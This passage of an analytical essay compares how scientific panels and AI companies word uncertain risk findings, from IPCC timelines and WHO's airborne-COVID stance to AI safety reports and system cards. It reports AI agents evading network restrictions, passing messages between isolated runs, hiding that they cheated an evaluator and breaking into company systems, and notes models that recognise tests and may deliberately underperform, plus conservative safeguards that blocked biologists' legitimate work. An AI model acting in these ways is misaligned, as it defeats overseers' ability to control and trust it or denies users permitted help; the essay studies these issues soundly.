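The date of the physical science report hardly changes between the options. The dispute is over the other two reports, and the fastest and slowest options differ by only nine or ten months. But if the mitigation report misses the 2028 summit, it cannot inform a stocktake until the next one, five years later, although governments could read it before then. Varadhan (2026), in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review*, warns that countries may have to decide their next steps without a consensus on questions such as how far some warming can be reversed.

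*IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) reports that many developed countries, small island states and least developed countries want all three reports in 2028. The Netherlands argued in March that publishing after the stocktake would make the assessment much less relevant to policy. The Cook Islands, supported by more than a dozen other countries, considered the review time sufficient.

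Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, China and Kenya are among the countries that want a slower schedule. They argue that developing countries need more time to coordinate their comments, especially if one review directly follows another or overlaps with the UN climate talks. Kenya added that authors need time to absorb the comments. Third World Network also reports a complaint at the February 2025 session that the authors' first meeting would come too soon after the timetable was approved. The original plan for the sixth assessment had allowed 6 more months between the two for the physical science report, 13 more for impacts and 14 more for mitigation.

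India has a stronger argument about the link to the stocktake. Stocktakes happen every five years and IPCC assessments take about seven, so meeting the 2028 deadline would not ensure that an assessment is ready for the following stocktake. An IPCC task group set up during the previous cycle considered shorter cycles, longer cycles with interim updates, and special reports for each stocktake, but it also ended in deadlock.

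Some critics doubt that these are the real reasons. A former IPCC author told Carbon Brief that opposing a deadline was a "clear tactic" to give climate science less influence over decisions. Saudi Arabia and Russia export a lot of oil and would presumably not mind a stocktake without a new report on cutting emissions. The least developed countries and many small islands have some of the smallest delegations, yet they mostly favour the faster schedule, which weakens the argument about capacity. None of this proves bad faith, because a government can have a self-interested reason for making a fair point. A schedule that gave reviewers more time but still finished before the summit would partly test whether the stated reasons are the real ones. The working groups' leaders offered a somewhat longer schedule in October 2025, but some governments still found it too compressed, according to the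 IPCC's *Progress with the timeline of the Seventh Assessment Report (AR7)* (2026).

Both camps have used the consensus rule to block each other. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, left the timetable off the provisional agenda for March 2026 because he saw no sign of flexibility. India, Saudi Arabia and others insisted on adding it, but by then some countries with few resources had decided not to attend, and other delegations had come without a mandate to negotiate. Delegates then considered a compromise that included a task group to work on the problem before the next session. Brazil, China, India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia backed it, but eleven countries, most of them European, rejected it (Carbon Brief, *IPCC*, 2026). Governments also could not approve the minutes of their three previous sessions, because Germany and France wanted the minutes to name the countries that had spoken and Saudi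 Arabia objected (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026*, 2026, and its report on the October 2025 session).

The Addis Ababa session also failed to agree on a budget, which left the IPCC without approved funding for 2027. Skea suspended the meeting, and governments resumed it online in December. On 4 December they agreed on the 2027 budget but put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Skea had told Carbon Brief in April that governments would have to decide before the end of 2026 for all the reports to be published by the end of 2028, a deadline they have in effect missed. Skea called the mood in December encouraging, but Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, said the work would continue "under very difficult conditions".

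The deadlock has so far delayed the work less than the number of failed meetings suggests. Governments have approved the work a year at a time, and the authors met in December 2025, within the period originally planned. If the impacts and mitigation reports slip into 2029, however, the main cause will be lack of agreement. The camp that wants a slower schedule mentions gaps in the research, but nobody has identified a particular result that the authors must wait for.

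A faster schedule also has risks. Under Option 1, governments would have to approve three long reports in about four months, after reviewing the drafts in quick succession. Small delegations would probably read less of them, and reviewers would catch fewer mistakes. Governments that felt rushed might also fight harder at the approval meetings. India says this happened in the sixth assessment, after the report's authors did not take developing countries' points seriously enough.

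Asking a panel a narrower question may be a better way to save time. In 2016 the IPCC agreed to write a special report on 1.5°C of warming at the request of the UN climate talks, and governments approved it in October 2018. It took about half as long as a main report, though that is still slow by the standards of a medical emergency.

### Two answers on airborne COVID-19

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) told the public on social media that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne". Four days later, the US National Academies sent the White House a short letter on whether people could spread the virus by breathing and talking. The letter described the research as limited but consistent with the virus becoming airborne through normal breathing. It also explained the gaps in the evidence. For example, researchers had found the virus's genetic material in the air of hospital rooms, but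 this did not show that the particles could infect anyone.

The National Academies were fast mainly because they had set up a standing committee on emerging infections a few weeks earlier, so they did not have to recruit a panel when the question came. The letter dealt with one narrow question, used studies that journals had not yet published, and did not need any government's consent. It was also nearly up to date when it appeared, because so little time had passed since the evidence cut-off.

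The WHO changed its position in steps. In early July 2020, 239 scientists supported an open appeal to recognise airborne spread. On 9 July the WHO wrote in a scientific brief that it could not rule out short-range spread through aerosols, fine particles that float in the air, in crowded and badly ventilated rooms. In April 2021 its public information page described people catching the virus by inhaling such particles. In December 2021, almost 21 months after the denial, the WHO added the word "airborne" to the page.

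Lack of evidence explains part of the delay. In March 2020 nobody had proved that airborne spread was common, and this is difficult to prove for any disease because people who share air usually also stand close together and touch the same things. Benedetta Allegranzi, who led the WHO's work on infection control, defended its position in the *New York Times* that July, saying that it considered airborne spread possible but did not have solid evidence for it.

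This defence justifies saying "we don't know yet", but not the flat denial in March. The denial ruled out airborne spread when the evidence against it was no better than the evidence for it. The case for airborne spread also grew stronger well before the WHO strengthened its wording. In May 2020, American health officials described a choir practice in Washington State where 52 of the 60 people who sang with one ill member became ill too.

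Disagreement over a word seems to have caused much of the remaining delay. Specialists in hospital infections traditionally used "airborne" for diseases such as measles or tuberculosis, which can travel far in tiny particles and call for respirators and special rooms. Scientists who study aerosols used it for anything people inhale from the air, including at close range. The two groups could agree about what had happened at the choir practice and still disagree about whether to call it airborne transmission. The WHO did not publish a common terminology until April 2024, after long consultations with health agencies and experts from several fields. Soumya Swaminathan, its chief scientist during the pandemic, acknowledged when she left in late 2022 that the organisation should have described the virus as airborne much earlier.

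A faster answer could have worsened the shortage of respirators. In the spring of 2020 there were not enough even for staff treating the sickest patients. If the WHO had called the virus airborne and hospitals had applied their usual rules, many could not have complied, and richer countries might have bought up the supply. If airborne spread had then turned out to be rare, the false alarm would have done serious harm. But advice to open windows and meet outdoors was easy to follow and would have done little harm if it had been wrong. The WHO could have published the finding and this advice at once, and decided separately who needed respirators.

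AI companies face a similar difficulty when a capability threshold automatically triggers expensive safeguards. Staff who are unsure whether the company can afford the safeguards have a reason to keep debating whether the model has reached the threshold. Reporting the test result before deciding which safeguards it requires would reduce that incentive.

### Mad cow disease and the lost caveat

British government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in November 1986. The government announced an expert working party on it 17 months later, in April 1988, so the longest delay came before the panel existed. The official BSE Inquiry, led by Lord Phillips, reported in 2000 that officials had restricted information about the disease during the first half of 1987.

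The panel itself worked quickly, and it gave its most urgent advice long before it finished its report. It had four members, with the zoologist Richard Southwood as chair, and first met in June 1988. It immediately advised the government to destroy the carcasses of visibly sick cattle, and the government began doing so in August. The full report appeared in February 1989, about eight months after the first meeting.

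The report called it "most unlikely" that BSE would affect human health, but added that the consequences would be "extremely serious" if this judgement was wrong. According to the Inquiry, people later repeatedly cited the report as if it had scientifically established that the risk was remote, when it had only offered a provisional opinion. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE was the probable cause of a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease. The new form has since killed 178 people in Britain.

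The panel lacked the evidence for a firm answer, and this was a bigger problem than getting its members to agree. They reasoned partly from scrapie, a similar disease of sheep that people had been exposed to for centuries without apparent harm. If BSE could infect humans, symptoms might not appear for many years, so the absence of human cases in 1989 was weak evidence of safety. The panel could fairly tell its critics that it had warned readers it might be wrong.

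However, the panel's warning was easy to overlook. The panel put no number on "most unlikely", and a reader could quote that sentence without the next one. The panel also did little to link its advice to the possible catastrophe. It advised manufacturers to keep certain cattle organs out of baby food, but did not recommend keeping them out of other people's food. The government banned these organs from all human food in November 1989.

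Waiting for proof would have meant waiting until people fell ill. A stronger warning in 1989 could have harmed farmers and the beef trade over a disease that might never have infected anyone. But the panel could have stated a rough probability and recommended a wider ban as a precaution. A hypothetical 5% chance of an epidemic is "most unlikely" and would still justify throwing away some offal. A company can similarly call serious misuse of its model "unlikely" without saying how bad the outcome would be.

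### An AI report that aged within six months

In October 2023 an American executive order required the Defense Department to commission a study of AI and biological risks from the National Academies. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* appeared 17 months later, in March 2025. It concluded that existing AI tools could design simpler biological molecules but could not yet design a new virus, largely because suitable data were lacking.

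In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported the first working virus genomes designed by AI. The viruses infect bacteria, not people, and the researchers had modelled them on a known virus.

This did not show that the report had been wrong in March. The report described what tools could do at the time, and its main concern was with viruses that could harm people. A tool that can redesign a small, well-studied bacterial virus may be of little use for anything more complicated. But anyone who remembered the report's conclusion as "AI can't design viruses" was out of date within six months, and the report had taken nearly three times that long to produce.

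There is no sign that disagreement among the members delayed this report or weakened its conclusion. The evidence that qualified the conclusion became public half a year after publication, so a panel of any size would have missed it. Publishing a few months sooner would have given readers the same conclusion while it was still current, but left less time for review. Predicting AI-designed viruses without evidence would have risked a false alarm, and perhaps restrictions on useful research, since viruses that kill bacteria may help treat infections.

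In a field that changes this quickly, updating a finding may matter more than finishing it sooner. A panel could keep its members on call after publication, as the National Academies did with their committee on infections, and issue a short brief when a new result affects one of its conclusions. Some international AI panels have started publishing such briefs. The original sentence would also have stayed useful for longer with a forecast beside it, such as the probability that AI would design a working virus of any kind by the end of 2026.

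## How international AI panels word their findings

Two international panels now assess the risks of AI, and they settle disputes over wording differently. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and its chair decides the final text. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who publish what they broadly accept. Unlike the IPCC, neither needs governments to approve its wording. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the second, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

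### One chair or forty members

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out rules for the first panel. The chair appoints the writers and decides the report's scope and content, "including wording in the final version". An advisory panel, made up of nominees from the countries at the summit and from the UN, comments on drafts. The chair tries to reach consensus with the nominees but decides alone if that fails. Nominees who still disagree can have their views printed in a footnote or an appendix.

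In the interim report of May 2024, Ireland's nominee objected that the language could make humanity's outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, which might reduce the report's influence on policymakers. The objection concerned the tone rather than a particular finding. Because the rules did not require unanimity, the report kept its original wording and included the objection. A unanimity rule would have let the nominee hold out for milder wording.

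The drawback is that the text depends heavily on the judgement of one person, Bengio. He has warned publicly for years that people could lose control of AI, but the report shows little sign of exaggerating that danger, since every edition has reported that experts disagree about it. The published rules cover only the first report's two editions (May 2024 and January 2025), but the 2026 edition also had a chair, a writing group and an advisory panel.

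In February 2026, the United States declined to back the report's new edition, although according to Bengio American officials had commented on earlier drafts. They gave no public reason, so it is unclear whether they objected to the content or to international bodies of this kind. About 30 other countries and organisations backed the report, including China and the European Union. At the IPCC, a dissatisfied government can bargain over each sentence, but here it could only withhold its support, which did not stop publication. The writers may still have softened the text beforehand in the hope of keeping American support, but outsiders could check this only by comparing drafts. The report also lost some authority in the country where most of the leading AI companies are based.

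Governments help choose the UN panel's members but have no say in what it publishes. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people applied, the Secretary-General recommended 40, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The United States voted against the appointments. No country may have more than two members, and members serve in a personal capacity. The FAQ gives no rule for settling disputes over wording.

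The first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), published in July, includes a disclaimer saying that it represents "a broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a slip for "unanimous". The disclaimer closely follows one in the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), except that the older one used the weaker phrase "majority consensus".

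Such a disclaimer makes strong sentences easier to publish, because members who dislike them can sign the report without seeming to agree with every word. But readers can't tell which sentences were disputed or by how many members, and the body of the report names no dissenters. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* criticizes a "smoothed broad consensus", although the panel's mandate is to document both agreement and disagreement.

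That criticism is fair for some subjects but not others. The economic forecasts in the July report range from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output under full automation. The report also cites a survey of economists whose median estimate was that AI would add about 1.2% a year to American productivity growth by 2030. The panel was therefore willing to publish widely differing numbers when other people had already collected them. The report has no comparable passage on loss of control.

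### Loss of control in five texts

The International AI Safety Report uses "loss of control" for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The 2025 edition says of loss of control that some experts "consider it implausible, some consider it likely to occur", and others see it as a "modest-likelihood risk" that deserves attention because it would be so severe, as quoted in e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*.

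The table shows this judgement in the three editions, the July report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and the panel's September brief. The panel introduces the brief in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief's wording on likelihood is as quoted in Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*.

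| Text | Today's systems | Likelihood in future | Change from the text before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | No significant risk | Implausible, likely or "low-likelihood", depending on the expert | |
| Report, January 2025 | Lack the necessary capabilities | Implausible, likely or "modest-likelihood", depending on the expert | Slightly stronger, for no stated reason |
| Report, February 2026 | Lack the capabilities but are improving | Experts still disagree | New evidence |
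| UN report, July 2026 | No overall judgement | Risk "grows significantly" as agents gain autonomy | Blurring |
| UN brief, September 2026 | Agents evaded a company's restrictions before people stopped them | Plausible or "highly unlikely", depending on the expert; no reliable estimate | New evidence, and partly clearer |

Between 2024 and 2025, the likelihood of loss of control attributed to the middle group of experts changed from "low" to "modest". Neither word has a number attached, so readers can't tell whether the experts had changed their minds, different experts had joined the group or an editor had preferred another adjective. The list of three opinions shows that experts disagree but not how many hold each view, so it would be true whether nine in ten found loss of control implausible or nine in ten found it likely.

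The 2026 edition kept the rule-out claim about current systems but added that these systems were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. Bengio said much the same at a public session that month, recorded in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Asked about the main changes since 2025, he pointed to agents that work for long periods, have access to passwords and the internet, and interact with one another. The 2026 edition also warned that models had become better at telling tests from real use, so tests might miss dangerous capabilities. This weakens the rule-out claim, because a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do.

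The UN's July report drops both the rule-out claim and the list of opinions, and instead warns that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as developers give agents more independence. That sentence is vague enough that someone who puts the risk at one in a million and someone who puts it at one in three could both sign it. The change doesn't clearly soften the finding, because leaving out the reassurance about current systems makes the text more alarming, while leaving out the experts who think loss of control is likely makes it less so.

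The July report is much more direct about safeguards. Its summary states that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking", and that evidence is accumulating of agents violating instructions. A later chapter describes the same methods as "underdeveloped", which is slightly milder. Galiani and colleagues also found that IPCC summaries were more severe than the detailed text, though one sentence can't establish a pattern here. A UN web page, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, goes further than the report's summary. It gives a "central warning" that safeguards "cannot keep pace" with AI's capabilities, while the summary doesn't single out any warning as central.

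The meaning of "loss of control" also changed. The July report never defines it. According to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), the September brief defines it as humans being unable to "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. This definition is easier to satisfy than the older one, since a system that resisted direction for a day and was then shut down for good could meet it. An incident in September could therefore count as a partial loss of control without contradicting February's judgement that current systems could not escape control altogether. Readers who compared only the headlines might think the experts had reversed themselves.

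### Biological misuse among the evidence gaps

The July report is vaguer about biological weapons. Its summary warns that novices may be able to use AI maliciously in six fields, with biotechnology listed fifth, after fraud, social engineering, cybersecurity and disinformation. Widespread AI-assisted fraud would seem to confirm the warning even if no model ever helped anyone with a pathogen.

The panel makes a clearer statement near the end, in a list of subjects on which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". It reports studies showing that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to develop and use bioengineered agents, but adds that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. Both points are compatible with the trials described earlier, in which a model helped novices plan laboratory work but did not measurably help them carry it out. The panel had good reason to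 be uncertain about the overall danger, but it listed a finding about the direction of change among the things it did not know, where a busy reader is unlikely to look for it.

The February edition of the International AI Safety Report said that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The UN panel's July report says only that developers have begun to restrict models that exceed "internally defined risk thresholds", without connecting this to biology, which softens the warning somewhat. The panel's members presumably knew about the earlier finding, since they cite the February edition in support of at least six other points.

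The panel's mandate may have contributed to the vagueness. The General Assembly limited the panel to non-military subjects. Under the report's interpretation, this excludes chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military. The exclusion doesn't cover civilian novices, so it doesn't explain the vagueness about them, but members may have found it easier to say little about the whole subject than to argue about where the boundary lies.

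### Results that arrive after the cut-off

Work on the January 2025 report stopped on 5 December 2024. About two weeks later, OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had done much better than its predecessors on tests of difficult problems in mathematics, science and programming. Bengio added a chair's note warning that AI had gained capabilities since the report was written and that nobody yet knew whether o3 posed major new risks. Adding the note so close to publication would have been harder if every change had needed 30 signatures. But the rest of the report stayed the same, so readers had to work out which conclusions the new results affected.

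Later in 2025 the same team began publishing short "Key Updates" between its annual reports. The first, in October, covered capabilities and their implications for risk, and the second, in November, covered safeguards. The October update reported that companies had strengthened their protections against biological misuse, almost four months before the next full report did. But Anthropic had announced the first of those protections in May, five months before the update.

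The UN panel has also worked quickly. Its members first met on 3 March 2026 and published their report about four months later, on 1 July, using some evidence from as late as May. By comparison, the IPCC's plan for its next physical science report allows 58 months.

The July report contains some errors made in haste. According to the body, roughly 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had jobs of a kind that did not exist in 1940. The summary gives the figure as "over 60% of jobs", uses 1945 as the starting year, and omits the United States. The bibliography also lists the 2026 International AI Safety Report twice. These mistakes don't affect the warnings about dangerous capabilities, but another week of checking would probably have caught them.

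### The brief on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026, two weeks after the UN report was published, the AI platform Hugging Face reported an attack on its servers. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its own models were responsible, according to Masaracchia, writing for the site DataEthics. The UN panel published its brief two months later, on 21 September. In July the panel had announced plans for briefs on topics such as the environment and child safety, so it evidently changed its priorities to address the incident.

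OpenAI's agents had begun misbehaving in May, while the panel was still writing its July report, but the panel could hardly have reported what neither company had yet disclosed. Gathering evidence took up some of the two months that followed, since the brief draws on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by the independent evaluator METR and wider research. Some of that time may still have been avoidable delay, because it was public in July that agents had broken into another company's systems.

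The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" in time for the week when world leaders gather at the UN. There was so little editing that one quotation from a panel member in the press release contains the same sentence twice. The panel promises to post updated versions at the same address and to list the earlier ones. If it does, outsiders can compare the versions and see whether editing softens any findings. That would be more useful than waiting for a polished first version, provided readers notice when a finding changes.

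The September brief describes what has already happened more plainly than the July report does. In July the panel wrote that AI systems had violated safety instructions "in laboratory settings". In September it named two companies, gave dates, and described how agents got around network restrictions, passed messages between test runs that should have been isolated from each other, tried to conceal that they had cheated an evaluator, and broke into some of both companies' systems. Unlike most sentences in the July report, each of these statements could be proved wrong. But most of the improvement came from having a documented case to describe, and the panel might have written just as plainly in July if it had known about one.

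The brief's discussion of what may happen next is clear about its limits but no more informative than the earlier texts. The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it does warn that stopping these agents does not show that people will be able to control more capable ones. This warning is more useful than "cannot rule out" because it identifies an inference that the evidence does not support. The panel could have gone further by having each member estimate the probability of a narrower event, such as another company's agents breaking into an outside organisation's systems during testing by the end of 2027.

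The press release is more dramatic than the brief, concluding that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The corresponding point in the brief, as Tucker and colleagues quote it, is that neither alignment (training a system to pursue the goals people intend) nor technical controls are "known to work perfectly". That is true of almost every safety measure in any industry, so the statement is too weak to be very useful. The press release makes a stronger claim, but it is hard to test because nobody has defined what would count as unravelling.

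Individual members have also spoken more strongly than the joint text. When the July report came out, the panel's other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, called the risks to societies, security and the human species already "too high", according to Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026). No sentence in the July report goes that far. The forty members may have been unable to agree on such a statement. They may also have left it out because whether a risk is too high depends partly on values, and under its mandate the panel is supposed to avoid prescribing policy.

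### Who did it, and who pays

Critics of both UN texts object less to the strength of the wording than to who it suggests is responsible for harm. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) calls one line in the July report sensible because it attributes harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions". Many other sentences in the report make AI itself the actor. According to the summary, for instance, without certain investments "AI risks widening inequality, displacing workers". A government can't regulate AI in the abstract, so a reader still has to work out which companies or employers would displace workers.

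Tucker and colleagues, including Virginia Dignum, who served on the UN's earlier advisory body, make a similar complaint about the September brief. They argue that OpenAI's system did what the company had set it up to do. OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, blocked the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few rules, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They object to wording that suggests human motives, such as the claim that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the good of the group. In their view, existing corporate liability law justifies action without a disputed story about catastrophe.

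The brief addresses part of this. A note explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, and attributes that behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". The brief also discusses liability, including the difficulty of proving causation and of deciding what counts as reasonable care. The panel needs no government's approval and was at least able to name OpenAI, an American company, in the brief's title, whereas Saudi Arabia and others kept fossil fuels out of the opening of the IPCC's 2023 summary. The press release is less direct, stating that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked" without saying who overlooked them.

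The two sides disagree mainly about whether better security would have been enough. If agents trained the same way would pursue unwanted goals even in a secure test, holding a company liable for poor security solves only part of the problem. If a badly designed task caused the behaviour, talk of misaligned goals makes an ordinary failure look mysterious. The incident alone can't settle this, because weak security and unwanted behaviour occurred together. Either way, the company chose both the training and the test, so the panel could have accepted the critics' point about responsibility without changing its technical conclusions.

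The panel's independence is also in dispute. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, reports that the panel has close ties to donors who helped finance OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose work it assesses. Under the UN's published safeguards, members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and the UN secretariat does not direct their scientific work. The July report also has a section on donors. But the FAQ includes no promise to make members' disclosures public, and Tech Policy Press argues that climate scientists had to earn trust through transparency.

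Readers can't tell from such ties which way a text would be slanted. An investor in OpenAI might want the panel to play down a break-in, or might welcome a report that makes the company's models look extraordinarily powerful. The September brief embarrasses OpenAI, which is some evidence that it wasn't written simply to protect the company, though Tucker and colleagues would reply that blaming the model protects the company in a subtler way. Publishing the disclosures, and noting which members took no part in drafting a passage because of them, would let readers judge. The International AI Safety Report has a related problem because AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, review its drafts. They can point out errors and also ask for milder wording, but the chair can refuse.

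### Alerts from the EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act gives a third group of experts, its scientific panel, a different way to raise concerns. Under Article 90, the panel can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or is capable enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules for systemic risk. The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons. The Commission can then demand documents from the developer, test the model itself and, if necessary, order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

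An alert needs only a reason to suspect a risk, so the experts do not have to agree on how likely or severe it is. After an incident like the one at Hugging Face, they could report that a company's agents had broken out of a test and leave the argument about loss of control for later. A false alert would also do less damage than a false public warning, because the Commission can investigate before anyone restricts a model. But alerts go to the Commission and not to the public, so regulators could learn of a danger quickly while everyone else waited for the next report.

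## How a test result becomes a conclusion in a system card

An AI company can publish its test results without the consent of any government or independent panel. Its employees run most of the tests, and its executives decide what to do about the results. Outsiders usually see some scores and a conclusion, but little of the reasoning that connects them.

### Who tests, who recommends and who decides

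At Anthropic, the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say, while OpenAI's leadership acts on recommendations from its Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the risk assessment. Claude may well notice gaps in a long argument, but nobody should rely on its opinion about whether it has hidden abilities.

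Google DeepMind adopted version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026. If a model reaches a critical capability level, staff prepare safeguards and write a "safety case", an argument that they have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an "appropriate corporate governance body" must approve the case before general release. The new version also adds "tracked capability levels", which trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards before a risk becomes critical, as *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains. If the only choice is between no extra safeguards and very expensive ones, employees have a reason to argue that a borderline model falls below the threshold, so adding a lower level could make honest reporting easier. But a company could also use the lower level for a model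 that ought to count as critical.

Outside testers have no vote, though companies sometimes act on their results. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused requests for help with evading screening when OpenAI's separate biological filters were switched off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. OpenAI could fix that flaw before launch, but it would be much harder to fix a model that is simply too capable.

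Companies use all these procedures mainly to decide which safeguards a model needs. Executives can make that decision without agreeing on how likely the model is to help someone build a weapon, so the decision can be sound even if the company never states its finding about that risk.

### Acting before the experts agree

After testing a model for a dangerous capability, a company can conclude that the model has it, that the model lacks it, or that the company cannot rule it out and will apply safeguards as a precaution.

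In May 2025, Anthropic activated "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3) protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It had designed these protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote the company's explanation that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Anthropic said that, because of rising test scores, it could no longer confidently deny that Opus 4 could give such help, but it did not claim that the model could.

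A precautionary decision needs much less agreement than a statement of fact. The five people in the invented trial disagreed about the chance of real help toward a weapon, with estimates from 35% to 90%. But if the safeguards cost a tenth as much as the harm they would prevent, they are worth having when that chance is above 10%, and all five estimates are. In general, if safeguards cost C and would prevent a harm of size H, people who disagree about the probability can still agree on the safeguards, as long as everyone's estimate is above C/H.

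OpenAI's handling of the first Astra model shows that "cannot rule out" can work well as a temporary answer. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the "Critical" level of cyber capability, without waiting for more tests. By 1 September it had more evidence, and it wrote in *Path to Astra* that it now believed the model met the threshold. *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that, in expert-led testing, the model found unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system and built working attacks on them.

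A temporary answer risks becoming permanent, because once the safeguards are in place, the company has less reason to find out how likely the capability is. Finding out would rarely change what it does next, but other people still need to know. If Opus 4 probably could help novices make weapons, a rival's equally capable model with weaker safeguards probably could too, and a government might want to act on that, whereas it might reasonably have other priorities if the chance was only 5%.

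Precaution can also block legitimate work. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer restrictions, for approved users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that the company made Fable's safeguards conservative so that it could release the model safely and quickly, and that they were triggered in under 5% of sessions. Those could still include a large share of biologists' sessions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic had evidently decided that most of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. Biologists had lost some legitimate help for about two months, which may have been a reasonable tradeoff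 if the alternative was a later release.

### What recent documents conclude

The table compares conclusions that the three companies published between September and November 2026. Anthropic's come from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's from its GPT-6.2 card, as quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Google's is a section heading in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) and concerns AI research, not weapons. The last column gives, for each conclusion, a suggested result that ought to change it.

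| Model and threshold | Conclusion | Expressed confidence | Result that should change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1: help with known biological or chemical weapons (CB-1) | Reached | Plain statement | Large laboratory trials in which novices do no better with the model |
| Fable 5.1: help with novel weapons (CB-2) | Not reached | Some uncertainty | Specialists design much better harmless stand-ins with the model than without it |
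| GPT-6.2 Astra: "High" for biology and chemistry | Reached | "Determined" | The same laboratory trials as for CB-1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra: "Critical" for cyberattacks | Reached | "Determined" | Skilled outside teams repeatedly fail to get working attacks on well-protected systems |
| Gemini 4 Argon: speeding up AI research | "No significant end-to-end acceleration" | Plain statement | Research speeds up markedly, after allowing for extra staff and computing power |

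These conclusions are much clearer than "may offer some help". But a finding that a model has reached one level often implies that it has not reached the next. When OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold for biology, it also left the model below Critical, which the summary that Mowshowitz quotes does not mention. Compared with the previous Astra, the model did slightly worse on the tests for High and slightly better overall on those for Critical. Mowshowitz doubts that it deserves the Critical label but is "not so confident" of this, partly because a model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform. SecureBio also found mixed changes and no distinct jump in biological capability.

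OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used for each biological threshold from "additional informational assessments", which helps readers see which results the conclusion depends on. Some of the exploratory biology tests could hardly support a conclusion alone. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. If a model got 15 of the 21 right, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 86%.

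Anthropic sometimes reaches a conclusion by comparing models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies on the model being no more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 makes a similar comparison with larger models. This saves effort and is sound if the older assessment was right and the new model is no better at the dangerous task in question. But a model that is weaker overall can still be better at that task, and any mistake in the older assessment carries over to the new one.

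Anthropic's August Risk Report breaks its argument into numbered claims, so readers can see which step to dispute. One claim is that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe, hidden bad intentions that affect their behaviour generally. Anthropic supports it with four lines of evidence, each of which makes such intentions only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Whether together they justify "very unlikely" depends on how much they overlap. Suppose someone starts at 50%, and each line alone would lower the chance to 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. The four together would lower it to about 1%, or odds of 1 to 81, if they are independent, but only to 25% if they all repeat the same evidence.

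### Scores that look alarming and conclusions that don't

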